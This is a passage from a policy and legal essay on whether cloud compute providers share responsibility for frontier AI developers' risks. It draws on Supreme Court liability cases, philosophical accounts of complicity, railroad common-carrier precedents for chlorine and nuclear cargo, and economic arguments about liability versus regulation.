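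Falling compute needs will enlarge this gap. Suppose, again for illustration, that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. A fixed threshold would miss it, while a lower one would catch more developers, and screening costs little only when there are few of them. Screening 2,000 customers at $1 million each would cost $2 billion. Egan and Heim proposed regular reviews of the threshold, which might also justify raising it if society learned to cope with certain abilities. Reviews would keep the rule up to date, but the choice between missing developers and paying to check many more would remain. The best case for a small scheme is that the newest abilities usually appear first in the largest training runs, so it could give some warning even if it could not stop what follows.

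Some of the largest developers also have no outside supplier to screen them. Google and Meta train their models in their own data centers. Heim and colleagues sensibly want the rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, but a company verifying its own identity is hardly an independent check. Only a regulator or an outside inspector could provide one in those cases.

### Privacy, names and purposes

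Privacy is a weaker objection to this proposal than to monitoring in general. To apply the threshold, the provider needs to know the chip-hours, the type of chip and perhaps how the cluster is connected. It already has this information from the customer's order and doesn't have to open any files. The checks would still collect the home addresses, birth dates and nationalities of directors and owners, and some of that information would go to the government. Foreign customers might prefer a cloud company in a country that asks for less, so both papers propose that other governments adopt similar rules. A developer asked to explain its plans would also be revealing them to a company that often sells a competing model. A regulator could reduce that worry by collecting the statement of purpose directly and telling the provider only whether to proceed.

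A more serious difficulty is that a customer's identity is a poor guide to its purpose. Most of the "high-risk" signs that Egan and Heim list concern who the customer is or where its money and data come from, such as a place on a sanctions list, ties to a hostile country, or unclear funding. Only one, a request for far more compute than today's leading models use, concerns the project itself. This focus on identity makes sense if the danger is a foreign army using a front company, but it helps much less if the danger is a well-known American laboratory that trains a powerful model with weak security.

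Egan and Heim ask for a statement of purpose but admit that providers would often struggle to verify it, because training and running a model can both need enormous amounts of compute. The November rule has the same difficulty, since it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. A data center that serves a Chinese retailer must therefore learn what the retailer does with the chips, which it can't determine from the size of the order.

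Even a true answer may not help much, because the most careful and the most careless developers could both say they are "training a general-purpose model", and neither can be sure in advance what the model will be able to do. A provider could learn more by asking how the developer will protect the model from theft, what it will test for and what would make it stop. Egan and Heim suggest that the check could confirm a customer's security and safety practices if the government made the industry's voluntary commitments binding. The provider would then compare the developer's evidence with a published standard, which is much easier than guessing the developer's intentions.

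## Whether knowing about a harmful use is enough for blame

A cloud company that asks a frontier developer how it protects its models may learn that the protections are inadequate. If it keeps supplying the developer, people will want to blame it for what it knew, whereas a company that never asked can deny knowing. Whether that blame is justified matters a great deal to the neutrality defense, because few providers can plausibly say they know nothing about their largest customers.

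American courts have dealt with versions of this question several times since 2023, and the supplier has usually won. The cases concern secondary liability, which is liability for someone else's wrong.

### Knowing that some customers do wrong

After an ISIS attack in Istanbul in 2017, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US law that lets Americans sue anyone who knowingly gives terrorists substantial assistance. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their sites to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' software recommended ISIS posts to users. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The Court said the appeals court had focused on how useful the platforms were to ISIS, when it should have considered whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack. Aiding and abetting means consciously taking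 part in a wrong to help it succeed, and nothing in the complaint suggested that ISIS got special treatment. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Thomas wrote that bad actors could equally misuse cell phones, email or the internet.

Serving everyone alike helped the companies, which gives the neutrality defense some legal support. But the Court did not require a strict link between a company's aid and a particular attack, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) explained, so a company that aided terrorists systematically enough might be liable without knowing of a specific plan.

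Mexico's government lost a similar suit two years later against seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits over criminals' use of guns but makes an exception for companies that take part in unlawful sales, so Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided dealers who sold guns illegally. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument on June 5, 2025, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

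The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Kagan's conclusion that a gun manufacturer does not become an accomplice of independent retailers by failing to make them obey the law. Kagan had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but Mexico had identified no particular sale. The manufacturers sold to distributors they did not control, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels.

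These defendants knew that some people were misusing their products, but the plaintiffs could not tie that knowledge to a particular wrong. A cloud company with thousands of small customers is in much the same position. The rulings help a supplier less if it has received complaints about particular accounts, as one internet company had.

### 163,148 notices and 32 terminations

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal sharing of songs and traces it to an internet connection. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices about its subscribers' connections. Cox's policy was to send warnings, then suspend service, and to consider ending service after 13 notices. In that period, it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying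 their bills. Sony also pointed to statements in which Cox employees seemed more concerned with protecting revenue than with acting on the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the identified infringement.

A jury found that Cox had willfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, a little under $100,000 per work. An appeals court vacated the award and ordered a new trial on damages, but upheld the main finding against Cox. The court held that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe copyrights is enough for contributory liability, which is liability for contributing to someone else's infringement.

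On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its customers to use the service that way. A plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, meaning it actively encouraged it through specific acts, or that it tailored its service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use.

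Both parts come from earlier cases. Grokster, a file-sharing company, lost in 2005 because it had promoted its software as a tool for copying music and films. Sony won in 1984 against film studios that had sued over its Betamax video recorder, because people could also use the machine lawfully to record a broadcast and watch it later. Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe, and its customers use the internet for many other things. Knowing about infringement and failing to do more about it could not substitute for intent.

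Ochoa (2026), a law professor, objects in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a recorder and had no further dealings with the buyer, so it could never learn which buyers were copying films to sell. Cox had a continuing relationship with each subscriber. Ochoa thinks the real question was whether a provider must end such a relationship once it learns that a particular user intends to infringe. Cloud companies are in the same position as Cox, except that they usually know more about their large customers.

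The protection Cox won resembles the older immunity of telegraph companies but has a different basis. The Sixth Circuit ruled in 2025 that broadband companies are not common carriers under the Communications Act. Cox was also free to turn subscribers away. It won because it did not intend the wrong, and any seller can raise that defense.

### Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had made the rule far too narrow. She would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting law available in copyright cases. Under that law, a court can sometimes infer intent from what a person knew. Someone who hands over a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may be liable for the shooting even without wanting it to happen.

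Cox lacked that kind of knowledge. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might be a teenager in the house or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections belonged to university housing, hospitals or smaller internet companies with thousands of users of their own. Sotomayor called this an "informational gap" and thought it defeated Sony's case. That left only indifference, which is not enough for aiding and abetting.

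She also described customers whom Cox could now serve without risk. One is a company that the provider knows runs a website hosting only pirated material. Another walks into the store and says that a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. The majority did not answer these examples, and its test seems to protect the provider in both.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) lists AI companies among those that copyright owners will find harder to sue over what users do after the ruling. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can imagine lawyers citing the case in disputes about AI systems that go wrong though nobody designed them to.

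But the decision interprets copyright law, and other laws differ. Ochoa notes that under the Supreme Court's 1982 trademark rule, a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. That is very close to the standard the Court rejected in *Cox*. He expects defendants to challenge the trademark rule next.

### What *Cisco* did not decide

The Court's most recent case in this line concerned a supplier that had allegedly done far more than ignore a harmful use. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has banned, sued the American company Cisco Systems in 2011, alleging that it had designed a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to find, arrest and torture them. According to Justice Sotomayor's summary of the complaint, Cisco's chief executive met China's president and supported the system's purpose, the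 company promised in its Chinese marketing to adapt the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and engineers in California built and later upgraded it.

If these allegations are true, Cisco could not use Twitter's defense, because it would have supplied a custom product and promoted it for the use that caused the harm. But in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court did not evaluate that conduct and decided only whether victims may sue under two statutes.

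The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. In the case against Cisco, six justices held that the statute gives courts power to hear such claims but does not let judges create new rights to sue, which is a job for Congress. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims sue a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Eight justices agreed that this does not cover people who merely help the torturer, and Sotomayor disagreed. The case ended before trial, so no court decided whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged, and the majority did not find that it had acted well.

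The ruling still has a large practical effect. Earlier suits under the 1789 statute had seldom reached a final judgment for the victims, but some had produced settlements worth millions of dollars, according to a footnote in the majority opinion. Advocates for victims have now lost much of that leverage. Scheffer (2026), a former US war crimes ambassador who had joined a brief on the victims' side, wrote in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the decision makes it harder to hold American companies liable for complicity in abuses overseas. An American compute provider that rents chips to a repressive police force now has less to fear from victims' lawsuits, but it can't use *Cisco* to argue that the rental was right.

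### A general cloud and a dedicated cluster

Suppose a cloud company rents standard servers to 5,000 firms and has received credible complaints that ten of them copy pirated books to train AI models. The company has not encouraged the copying, and its servers have many lawful uses. Under *Cox*, it is not liable for contributing to the infringement, even if it knows which firms they are and keeps taking their money. Many people would reasonably think it had behaved badly.

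Now suppose the same company builds a cluster of 100,000 chips that only one frontier developer will use. The developer specifies the chips, the network and the layout of the building. The company's engineers have seen the developer's security plans and think thieves could easily steal the finished model and use it for cyberattacks.

The company has tailored its service to a particular customer, but not in the Court's sense, because the cluster is not tailored to a particular wrong. The same machines could train a translation model or a drug-design tool, and another tenant could use them next year. The company also does not encourage theft or hacking by advertising its partnership with the developer. The cluster probably passes the test as easily as the Betamax did.

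The ruling fits compute providers less well than that result suggests. Thomas's introduction describes a company that merely provides a service "to the general public", knowing that some people will misuse it. A single developer with a negotiated contract is not the general public, and neither were the two customers that supplied most of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. A plaintiff could argue that the ruling protects only mass-market services. That argument would probably fail, because the formal test covers any "provider of a service" and gives plaintiffs only two ways to prove intent, but the Court was not deciding a case like this.

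Sotomayor's approach would not clear the company so quickly. Unlike a provider serving a household with an unknown teenager in it, the company knows exactly who its customer is. But it is not certain that harm will follow. The man with the gun in her example knows that someone will be shot, whereas the engineers know only that a theft is likely enough to worry them. The cyberattack would also be committed by a stranger, not the customer. Secondary liability requires a wrong by the person the supplier helped, and a developer with careless security may not have committed a legal wrong. Much of what people fear from advanced AI has this form, and rules about helping wrongdoers cover it badly.

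The company could still lose its protection through its own conduct. Part of the evidence against Grokster was that it tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that courts had forced to shut down. A provider that sought out developers whom other clouds had dropped for recklessness, and advertised that it asked no questions, would look much more like Grokster than like Cox. It might also fail the tailoring part if it sold software whose only real function was to hide illegal training runs from regulators.

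*Cox* also did not change vicarious liability, under which a company answers for an infringement that it had the power to stop and profited from directly. Ochoa reports that most courts treat the ability to cut off access as sufficient control. The appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. Some deals between cloud companies and developers include a share of the developer's revenue, so the provider earns more as the model sells more. A copyright owner would still have to show that the extra money came from the infringement itself, but the provider could not rely on the flat-fee argument that cleared Cox.

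### Two philosophers' accounts of complicity

A supplier that wins in court may still deserve blame. Philosophers use "complicity" to mean sharing the blame for someone else's wrong, and they disagree about what makes someone complicit.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat blame for helping with a wrong as a matter of degree. In their view, it depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributed, and whether the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The helper's responsibility depends on whether it acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing, and knew that what it contributed to was wrong. Ignorance is no excuse if the helper should have known. Assessing the contribution includes asking how central the help was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether the helper could take it back.

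They combine these factors in a rough formula, blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S), where R is the helper's responsibility, B is the badness of the wrong, C is the size of the contribution and S is shared purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but in the formula shared purpose adds to blame and is not required for it. If a supplier hates what its customer is doing, S is zero and so is the second term, but the first term stays the same.

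This account counts against the supplier of the dedicated cluster. The supplier chose the sale freely and knew about the weak security. Its contribution is central, because nobody can train a frontier model without a very large cluster, and it could withdraw its help, because it controls the machines. The developer's option to rent from someone else doesn't clear the supplier, because Lepora and Goodin count help that could have been essential even if others were ready to provide it. The supplier's best answer is that B, the badness of the harm, is uncertain. A natural extension is to discount B by the chance of harm, but a one percent chance of something ten thousand times worse than a burglary still outweighs a certain burglary.

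This account can seem to blame too many people. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) observes that the electric company makes copyright infringement possible too. But an electric company generally has to serve the customer and seldom knows what the current is for, so it bears almost no responsibility even though its contribution is essential. An organization can also be to blame in this sense and still be right to act as it does. Lepora and Goodin's main example is the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees in camps run by people who had taken part in the 1994 genocide. The agencies knew that some of their aid strengthened the killers, but leaving would have abandoned the refugees. A cloud company might likewise argue that a developer's work does enough good to justify the risk, but then it is defending the developer's project and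 can no longer call itself neutral.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, however little difference each of them makes. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the outcome much. Kutz holds that each airman still shares accountability for the raid because he meant to contribute to it.

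Kutz blames the indifferent seller less. A chip company that fills an order at its list price knows what the buyer plans to do, but it isn't acting as part of the buyer's project. It may still be reckless, which would be its own fault rather than a share in the buyer's. By contrast, a cloud company that owns part of the developer, helps design its training system and takes a share of its revenue is a partner in building the model. If the developer builds it recklessly, the cloud company shares in that recklessness. It doesn't share in a later cyberattack in the same way, because the attacker was never part of the project.

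Lepora and Goodin's account seems better suited than Kutz's to a supplier that knows the risk, doesn't want the harm and profits from the sale. A man who sells a rifle to a customer who has just said he will murder someone does something terrible even if he cares only about the price, and it is strange to call him complicit only if the two share a project. Kutz's account does explain why equity stakes and joint engineering should raise more suspicion, which a measure of contribution alone might miss.

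Profit matters mainly because a company that earns billions from a customer can afford to look into the risk, though neither view treats it as a separate factor and most sellers profit innocently. It matters more when the company's revenue rises with the wrongdoing. That was part of the evidence against Grokster, which earned more from advertising as more people used its software.

### Why courts want a narrower rule

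Courts have good reasons not to enforce a theory like Lepora and Goodin's. Blame comes in degrees, but a company that loses a lawsuit may have to pay for the whole harm. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company willfully infringes, and an internet provider facing that risk would disconnect households based on an accusation. Ochoa, who preferred Sotomayor's approach to the majority's, agrees that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty. A clear rule also lets a supplier know before a sale whether it is taking a legal risk.

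Judges also doubt that they should write the rules. In the gun case, according to Howe at SCOTUSblog, Justice Jackson wrote separately that Mexico was faulting the industry for practices "that legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". A jury deciding whether a lawful training run was too dangerous would be making safety policy with no statute to guide it.

A rule based on knowledge would also discourage suppliers from learning about their customers. If a cloud company became liable because its questionnaire turned up bad security, its lawyers would advise it to stop sending questionnaires. Patent law partly addresses this problem by treating a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it, but merely failing to ask does not meet that standard. Under *Cox*, by contrast, a provider can ask whatever it likes without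 adding to its copyright liability.

Unfortunately, it can also ignore the answers. Congress tried to prevent this in 1998 by protecting internet companies from certain copyright claims if they had a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Cox's lawyer conceded that this protection would no longer have any effect under the rule Cox sought and won. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could change the incentives or make some of the requirements mandatory.

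The worry about cutting off innocent households hardly applies to a frontier developer. Ending its contract may hurt its employees and users, but no family loses internet access because of what a neighbor did. The provider can also raise its concerns with the developer and hear the reply before deciding. Judges would still be poorly placed to rule on whether a model is safe to train. That is a reason for courts to hold back, but it does not excuse a provider for ignoring what its own engineers have told it.

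## How neutral carriers have handled dangerous cargo

American law has required railroads to carry chlorine and spent nuclear fuel, and regulators have overruled railroads that called the cargo too dangerous. This is evidence against the view that neutrality is acceptable for telephone calls but not for inputs with catastrophic potential, meaning those that could contribute to harm too large for anyone to compensate or undo. People who hold that view would argue that suppliers of such inputs have to judge their buyers, and that treating them all alike is a fault. If so, the neutrality defense would fail for frontier AI even if Congress made every cloud company a common carrier.

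### An unmarked crate

On March 11, 1866, a man brought a 329-pound wooden case to a wharf in New York and asked an employee of Wells, Fargo & Co., then an express carrier, to send it to California. The day's steamer had already left, so the employee let him leave the case at his own risk. It looked like ordinary freight, and nobody asked what was in it. It left ten days later with several thousand other cases.

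The case was leaking something that looked like sweet oil when it reached San Francisco in April. Wells Fargo took it to its offices, as it did with all damaged freight, and an employee began opening it with a mallet and chisel. The nitroglycerin inside exploded, killing everyone in the room and badly damaging the building and the buildings next to it.

Wells Fargo paid to repair the part of the property it rented. The landlord, Parrot, sued for the damage to the rest. His lawyers argued that a company that puts unknown boxes on crowded ships must find out what is in them, and that the late delivery, the missing straps and a sender whose name nobody took should have aroused suspicion.

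In *The Nitro-glycerine Case* (1872), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Wells Fargo. Justice Field reasoned that presuming carriers to know the contents of every package would require letting them refuse any package they had not inspected, and the law gave them no such right. A carrier could insist on knowing the contents only if the package's appearance or some other circumstance gave it good reason to suspect danger. Wells Fargo had no such reason, so it had not been negligent, and the plaintiff, Parrot, had to bear the loss.

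This is a very clear example of the carrier's bargain, in which the carrier was excused for its ignorance because the law limited its right to ask. But the protection was narrow. Field wrote that extreme care in one state of knowledge would be "gross negligence with different knowledge". Nitroglycerin had been on sale for only about a year, and few people had heard of it. Another shipment had destroyed a steamer at Aspinwall, on the Isthmus of Panama, eight days before the San Francisco explosion, but the news had not yet arrived. A carrier that used a hammer on a leaking crate a year later would have had a much weaker case. In July 1866 Congress passed a law on how shippers had to pack and label nitroglycerin.

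Compute providers would have trouble applying this precedent to their largest customers. No law stops them from asking what a customer intends to do, and an order for many thousands of linked chips is easier to notice than one plain box among several thousand.

### Twenty-two railroads and spent nuclear fuel

In the 1970s, 22 eastern railroads knowingly hauled spent fuel from nuclear reactors and lower-level waste such as contaminated work clothes, but left both out of their published rates because they preferred private contracts. *Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (Peck, 1979), a Sixth Circuit opinion, describes the typical terms. The railroad could end service at will and limited its liability for accidents. The shipper had to arrange the connecting lines, and the cargo moved slowly along chosen routes in special trains of fewer than five cars.

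In 1976 a federal energy agency and several utilities complained to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created in 1887 to regulate railroads. The Commission ordered the railroads to publish reasonable rates for the material. The railroads saw this as an order to carry it for anyone, and challenged it in court.

The railroads argued that they were not common carriers of nuclear material because they had never offered to carry it for the public. Judge Peck answered that a railroad's duties came from the statute and from public need, so a railroad could not avoid them by calling itself a private carrier. The railroads had been moving this cargo for years. The Commission had found that using trucks instead would take many more trips, which would make accidents more likely and expose more people to radiation.

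Cloud companies also deal with frontier developers through private contracts. If Congress passed a statute for cloud companies like the one for railroads, *Akron* suggests that these contracts would do little to exempt the companies from it.

The railroads also argued that the cargo was too dangerous, and even described their own safety records as "lamentably poor". Peck upheld the Commission's reply that a railroad could not call a shipment too hazardous to move if it met the safety rules that the Department of Transportation (DOT) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had written for such cargo. A railroad that thought the rules too weak should have told those agencies. Peck noted that none of the 22 railroads had taken the chance to comment.

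Railroads could still propose stricter practices than the rules required, such as special trains, and the Commission could approve them after considering factors such as the population along the route, the state of the track and the railroad's accident record. The debate about cloud providers tends to overlook this arrangement. A provider with a duty to serve could lose the power to refuse a developer outright and still demand better security than the legal minimum, as long as a public body agreed that the demand was reasonable.

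### Chlorine through Houston and Dallas

Chlorine purifies drinking water and is used to make plastics and many other products. It is also a poison gas that railroads move in pressurized tank cars. In January 2005, a train collision in Graniteville, South Carolina, broke one open and killed nine people. The toll could be far higher in a city. The rail union BLET cited a newspaper report of a Homeland Security estimate that an attack on one tank car could kill 17,500 people and hospitalize more than 100,000.

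In early 2009 a Utah company, US Magnesium, asked Union Pacific for rates to ship chlorine to four places in or near Houston, Dallas and two Louisiana towns. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2009), the trips would average 1,900 miles and pass through two "High Threat Urban Areas", as defined by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and several other large cities. Union Pacific declined to quote rates. It said the long trips would create unnecessary risk because all four destinations had ample chlorine within 300 miles, and the Louisiana ones within 70. It asked the Surface Transportation Board, which had replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission as the railroad regulator, how far its duty as a common carrier went.

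Union Pacific had a good argument, better than the nuclear railroads' argument. It proposed a less dangerous way for the customers to get what they needed, and it did not object to chlorine as such. It also said that other government agencies had pressed it to find ways to reduce such shipments.

Those agencies did not support it. Chemical Facility Security News (2009), a specialist blog, quotes the TSA's reply that granting the petition would not improve safety or security and might have unintended consequences. The DOT replied that existing safeguards addressed the risk and that only Congress could change the carrier's duty.

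The Board ruled against Union Pacific that June. Its reasoning appears in a later opinion by the federal appeals court in Washington, Rogers (2013), in *James Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board and United States of America*. A railroad must carry hazardous material once the appropriate agencies have issued comprehensive safety rules for it, as the DOT and the TSA had done for chlorine. Letting Union Pacific refuse would have replaced those agencies' judgment about safety with another.

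Chemical distributors welcomed the ruling. In Bulk Transporter's *NACD hails ruling affirming railroad's hazmat obligation* (2009), their trade association pointed out that the duty exists to make railroads provide service they would rather refuse, and that shippers often have only one railroad available. The association thought an exception for this shipment would have endangered the whole duty. That seems exaggerated, since the Board could have written a narrow exception. But if each railroad could decide which journeys were worth the risk, shippers could not plan, and the next railroad on the route might decide differently.

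Union Pacific then had to serve, and the dispute shifted to price. Chemical Facility Security News' *USM v UP Oral Arguments* (2009) describes a separate dispute over chlorine bound for Arizona, in which US Magnesium complained that the railroad's published rates on two routes were 568 and 422 percent of its variable cost. Union Pacific replied that new safety rules had raised its costs, mainly by requiring automatic train-control systems on main lines that carry such cargo, and that chlorine shippers should cover those costs. A cloud company with a duty to serve might likewise try to price out a developer it thought too risky.

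The Board also refused to let new carriers choose their cargo. In 2011 James Riffin and a partner applied to run about 800 feet of track in New Jersey on condition that they would never have to carry poison gases, saying the insurance would cost too much. The Board rejected the application because a carrier can't make its legal duty depend on whether it thinks the duty is "worth it", and the appeals court upheld the decision in 2013.

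### Rules that somebody else had written

According to Judge Rogers, comprehensive safety rules for a type of cargo can make a shipper's request "presumptively reasonable," and a railroad must meet reasonable requests. The spent-fuel and chlorine rulings both rest on this. The railroads could not call a cargo too dangerous because expert agencies had already decided how to move it safely enough. In 1866 no agency had written any rules for nitroglycerin, and Wells Fargo was excused because of its honest ignorance.

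If no agency has examined a cargo and written rules for it, a request to carry it is not presumed reasonable, and the Board would have to consider all the circumstances, including how dangerous the cargo is. A carrier's neutrality therefore depends on someone else having already judged whether the cargo is safe enough to carry.

As of December 2026, no American agency does this for frontier training. The November rule on chips covers who may use them, not whether a given model is safe to build. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers and can't license a training run. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but each developer writes its own plan and chooses its own limits. The European Union's AI Act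 goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to secure the models against theft. The code of practice that fills in the details still leaves developers a lot of room to decide which risks are acceptable.

Rules for shipping chlorine specify the type of tank car and the handling procedures, so a rail clerk can tell whether a shipment complies. A cloud company's sales team has no comparable standard for checking a proposed training run. The US government ordered Anthropic to shut down two models in 2026, which shows that officials will act when alarmed, but suppliers can't use an order issued after the fact to check new projects.

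Because no rules govern the training, the law allows a cloud company to serve everyone. But the company can't rely on the railroad's reason for not worrying about its cargo, which was that the Department of Transportation had already considered the risks.

### Who pays when the cargo escapes

Common carriers are supposed to accept a duty to serve in exchange for protection from blame, but railroads got little of that protection when they carried dangerous cargo. They remained liable for their own negligence and feared that one bad accident would ruin them. Before the chlorine case, the Association of American Railroads had asked shippers of the most hazardous materials to become full partners in moving them safely, and railroads had tried surcharges, special routes and restrictions on where they would pick up or deliver.

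Union Pacific next tried a clause in its published terms that would require shippers of poison gases to cover all the railroad's liabilities except those that its own negligence or fault had helped cause. It asked the Surface Transportation Board to declare the clause reasonable. In April 2013 the Board refused, saying that the clause was too broad and that Union Pacific had not supported it adequately (Surface Transportation Board, 2013).

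Chemical Facility Security News' *STB Order on TIH Liability Indemnification* (2013) explains why the indemnity clause was too broad. The clause was not limited to harm from the gas, so a shipper might have had to pay for an ordinary accident that happened to involve its tank car. It also covered smaller losses that the railroad could insure against. Union Pacific had bought $1.2 billion of liability insurance in 2012 and said that a catastrophic release in a big city could cost tens to hundreds of billions. The Board did not object to indemnities in general, and it might well have approved a clause limited to uninsurable losses from the gas itself.

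A lawyer for the chlorine industry later said that the railroad had wanted protection for its own mistakes. That is unfair judging by the wording of the clause, which excluded the railroad's mistakes from protection. But lawyers can argue for years about whether a railroad's fault contributed to an accident, so the shippers had reason to worry about who would pay in the meantime.

Congress had solved this problem differently for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, the operator of a large reactor must buy the private insurance available, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every U.S. reactor operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs. The two sources together provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that, and Congress has promised to consider what further help the victims need.

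The coverage also protects other companies that might be liable, including suppliers and the carriers that move fuel to and from the plant. A railroad hauling spent fuel therefore faces much less financial risk from an accident than one hauling chlorine. Its protection comes from the reactor operators' insurance and an act of Congress, and doesn't depend on whether it serves everyone alike.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, and they have a point, because the public bears accident costs above $16 billion. In return, the industry is closely regulated, and nobody can run a reactor without a license from the NRC. Frontier developers and their suppliers have no liability cap, compulsory insurance, shared fund or licensing requirement.

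### When the harm is larger than the firm

Liability makes firms careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, but no firm can pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* explains that this is one reason catastrophes are harder for the law to handle than ordinary accidents. If p is the chance of harm, H its size and A the firm's assets, the expected harm is p × H, but the firm expects to pay only p × min(H, A).

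Suppose a developer worth $500 billion plans a project with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can pay at most $500 billion before it is bankrupt, so its expected payment is only $0.5 billion. It has a financial reason to spend up to $0.5 billion on removing the risk, while society would gain from spending up to $10 billion. A $2 billion precaution that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $0.25 billion, so a developer that considered only its legal exposure would skip it.

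If the worst case were $100 billion in damage, the developer could pay in full. Its expected payment would equal the expected harm, $0.1 billion, so liability alone would give it the right incentive. Once the harm exceeds what the developer owns, a worse accident costs it nothing extra. Its expected payment would be half a billion dollars whether the damage were $10 trillion or $20 trillion.

These figures probably overstate how well liability would work. Much of a developer's value is a guess about future profits and would largely vanish after a catastrophe, leaving victims with much less than $500 billion to collect. Money can't compensate the dead. Victims must also identify who caused the harm and prove it, which may be impossible if, say, an attacker used a stolen model and left no trace.

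Shavell's argument is also a reason to consider making the cloud provider liable. If the law held a provider worth $3 trillion liable alongside the developer, the two would have $3.5 trillion between them, and the expected payment in the example would rise from $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion. That is still only about a third of the expected harm, and holding the provider liable would require a much broader rule on secondary liability than the one the Supreme Court has adopted. But it would give the provider, which has a great deal to lose, a reason to ask about security before signing the contract.

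Shavell compared regulation and liability on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer can pay, whether victims would sue, and what the system costs to run. He did not conclude that regulation is always better. The case for regulation is stronger when wrongdoers can't pay or might escape a lawsuit. The case for liability is stronger when private parties know more about the risk than the regulator does, because a regulator that understands an activity poorly will forbid safe things and allow dangerous ones.

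For chlorine, this points fairly clearly toward safety rules, since DOT engineers can understand a tank car about as well as a railroad can. AI is harder to regulate this way because frontier developers know much more about their models than any agency does, and methods change every few months, so detailed rules could be out of date before they were published. Shavell thought that combining safety rules with liability is often best, and that seems right here. A regulator could require what it can check, such as strong security and outside testing, and the courts could deal with the rest. Neither would work if suppliers and developers could each shift responsibility to the other.

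### Inputs that need an approved buyer

Sellers of some dangerous inputs work under a different system, in which the buyer needs approval first. In the United States, anyone who holds enriched uranium or plutonium needs a license, normally from the NRC. Before transferring material, the supplier has to check that the recipient's license covers that type, form and amount. The supplier can then treat all license holders alike, without judging the quality of their laboratories or the value of their research.

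Chemicals are more difficult because many have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, sorts them into lists by how directly they lead to weapons and how much industry needs them. Countries may trade the most dangerous ones only for purposes such as medicine and research, while common industrial chemicals move with far fewer checks.

In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with more than a thousand tons of thiodiglycol, a chemical used by textile and ink makers, which Iraq turned into mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes despite the chemical's peaceful uses, finding that he had known what it was for. He had a single customer, very large orders and good reason to suspect the purpose, so his position was very different from that of a company that sells dye to thousands of factories.

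Screening of synthetic DNA orders is still only partly in place. Laboratories order custom strands by mail, and a few strands could in principle help someone rebuild a dangerous virus. Since 2009, a group of large suppliers has voluntarily compared orders with the genes of dangerous organisms and checked who is ordering. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. Suppliers that screen have to use some judgment of their own, because no license establishes in advance that an order is acceptable.

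A DNA company can detect danger from the order itself, because a strand that matches smallpox is suspicious no matter who wants it. A cloud company can learn only the size of the cluster from an order, so uranium is a better model for large training runs than DNA. The provider would check whether the developer is licensed, since it mostly can't verify what the cluster will be used for. Like an identity check, a license would make sense only for the dozen or so developers with the largest clusters.

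### Chips and nuclear weapons

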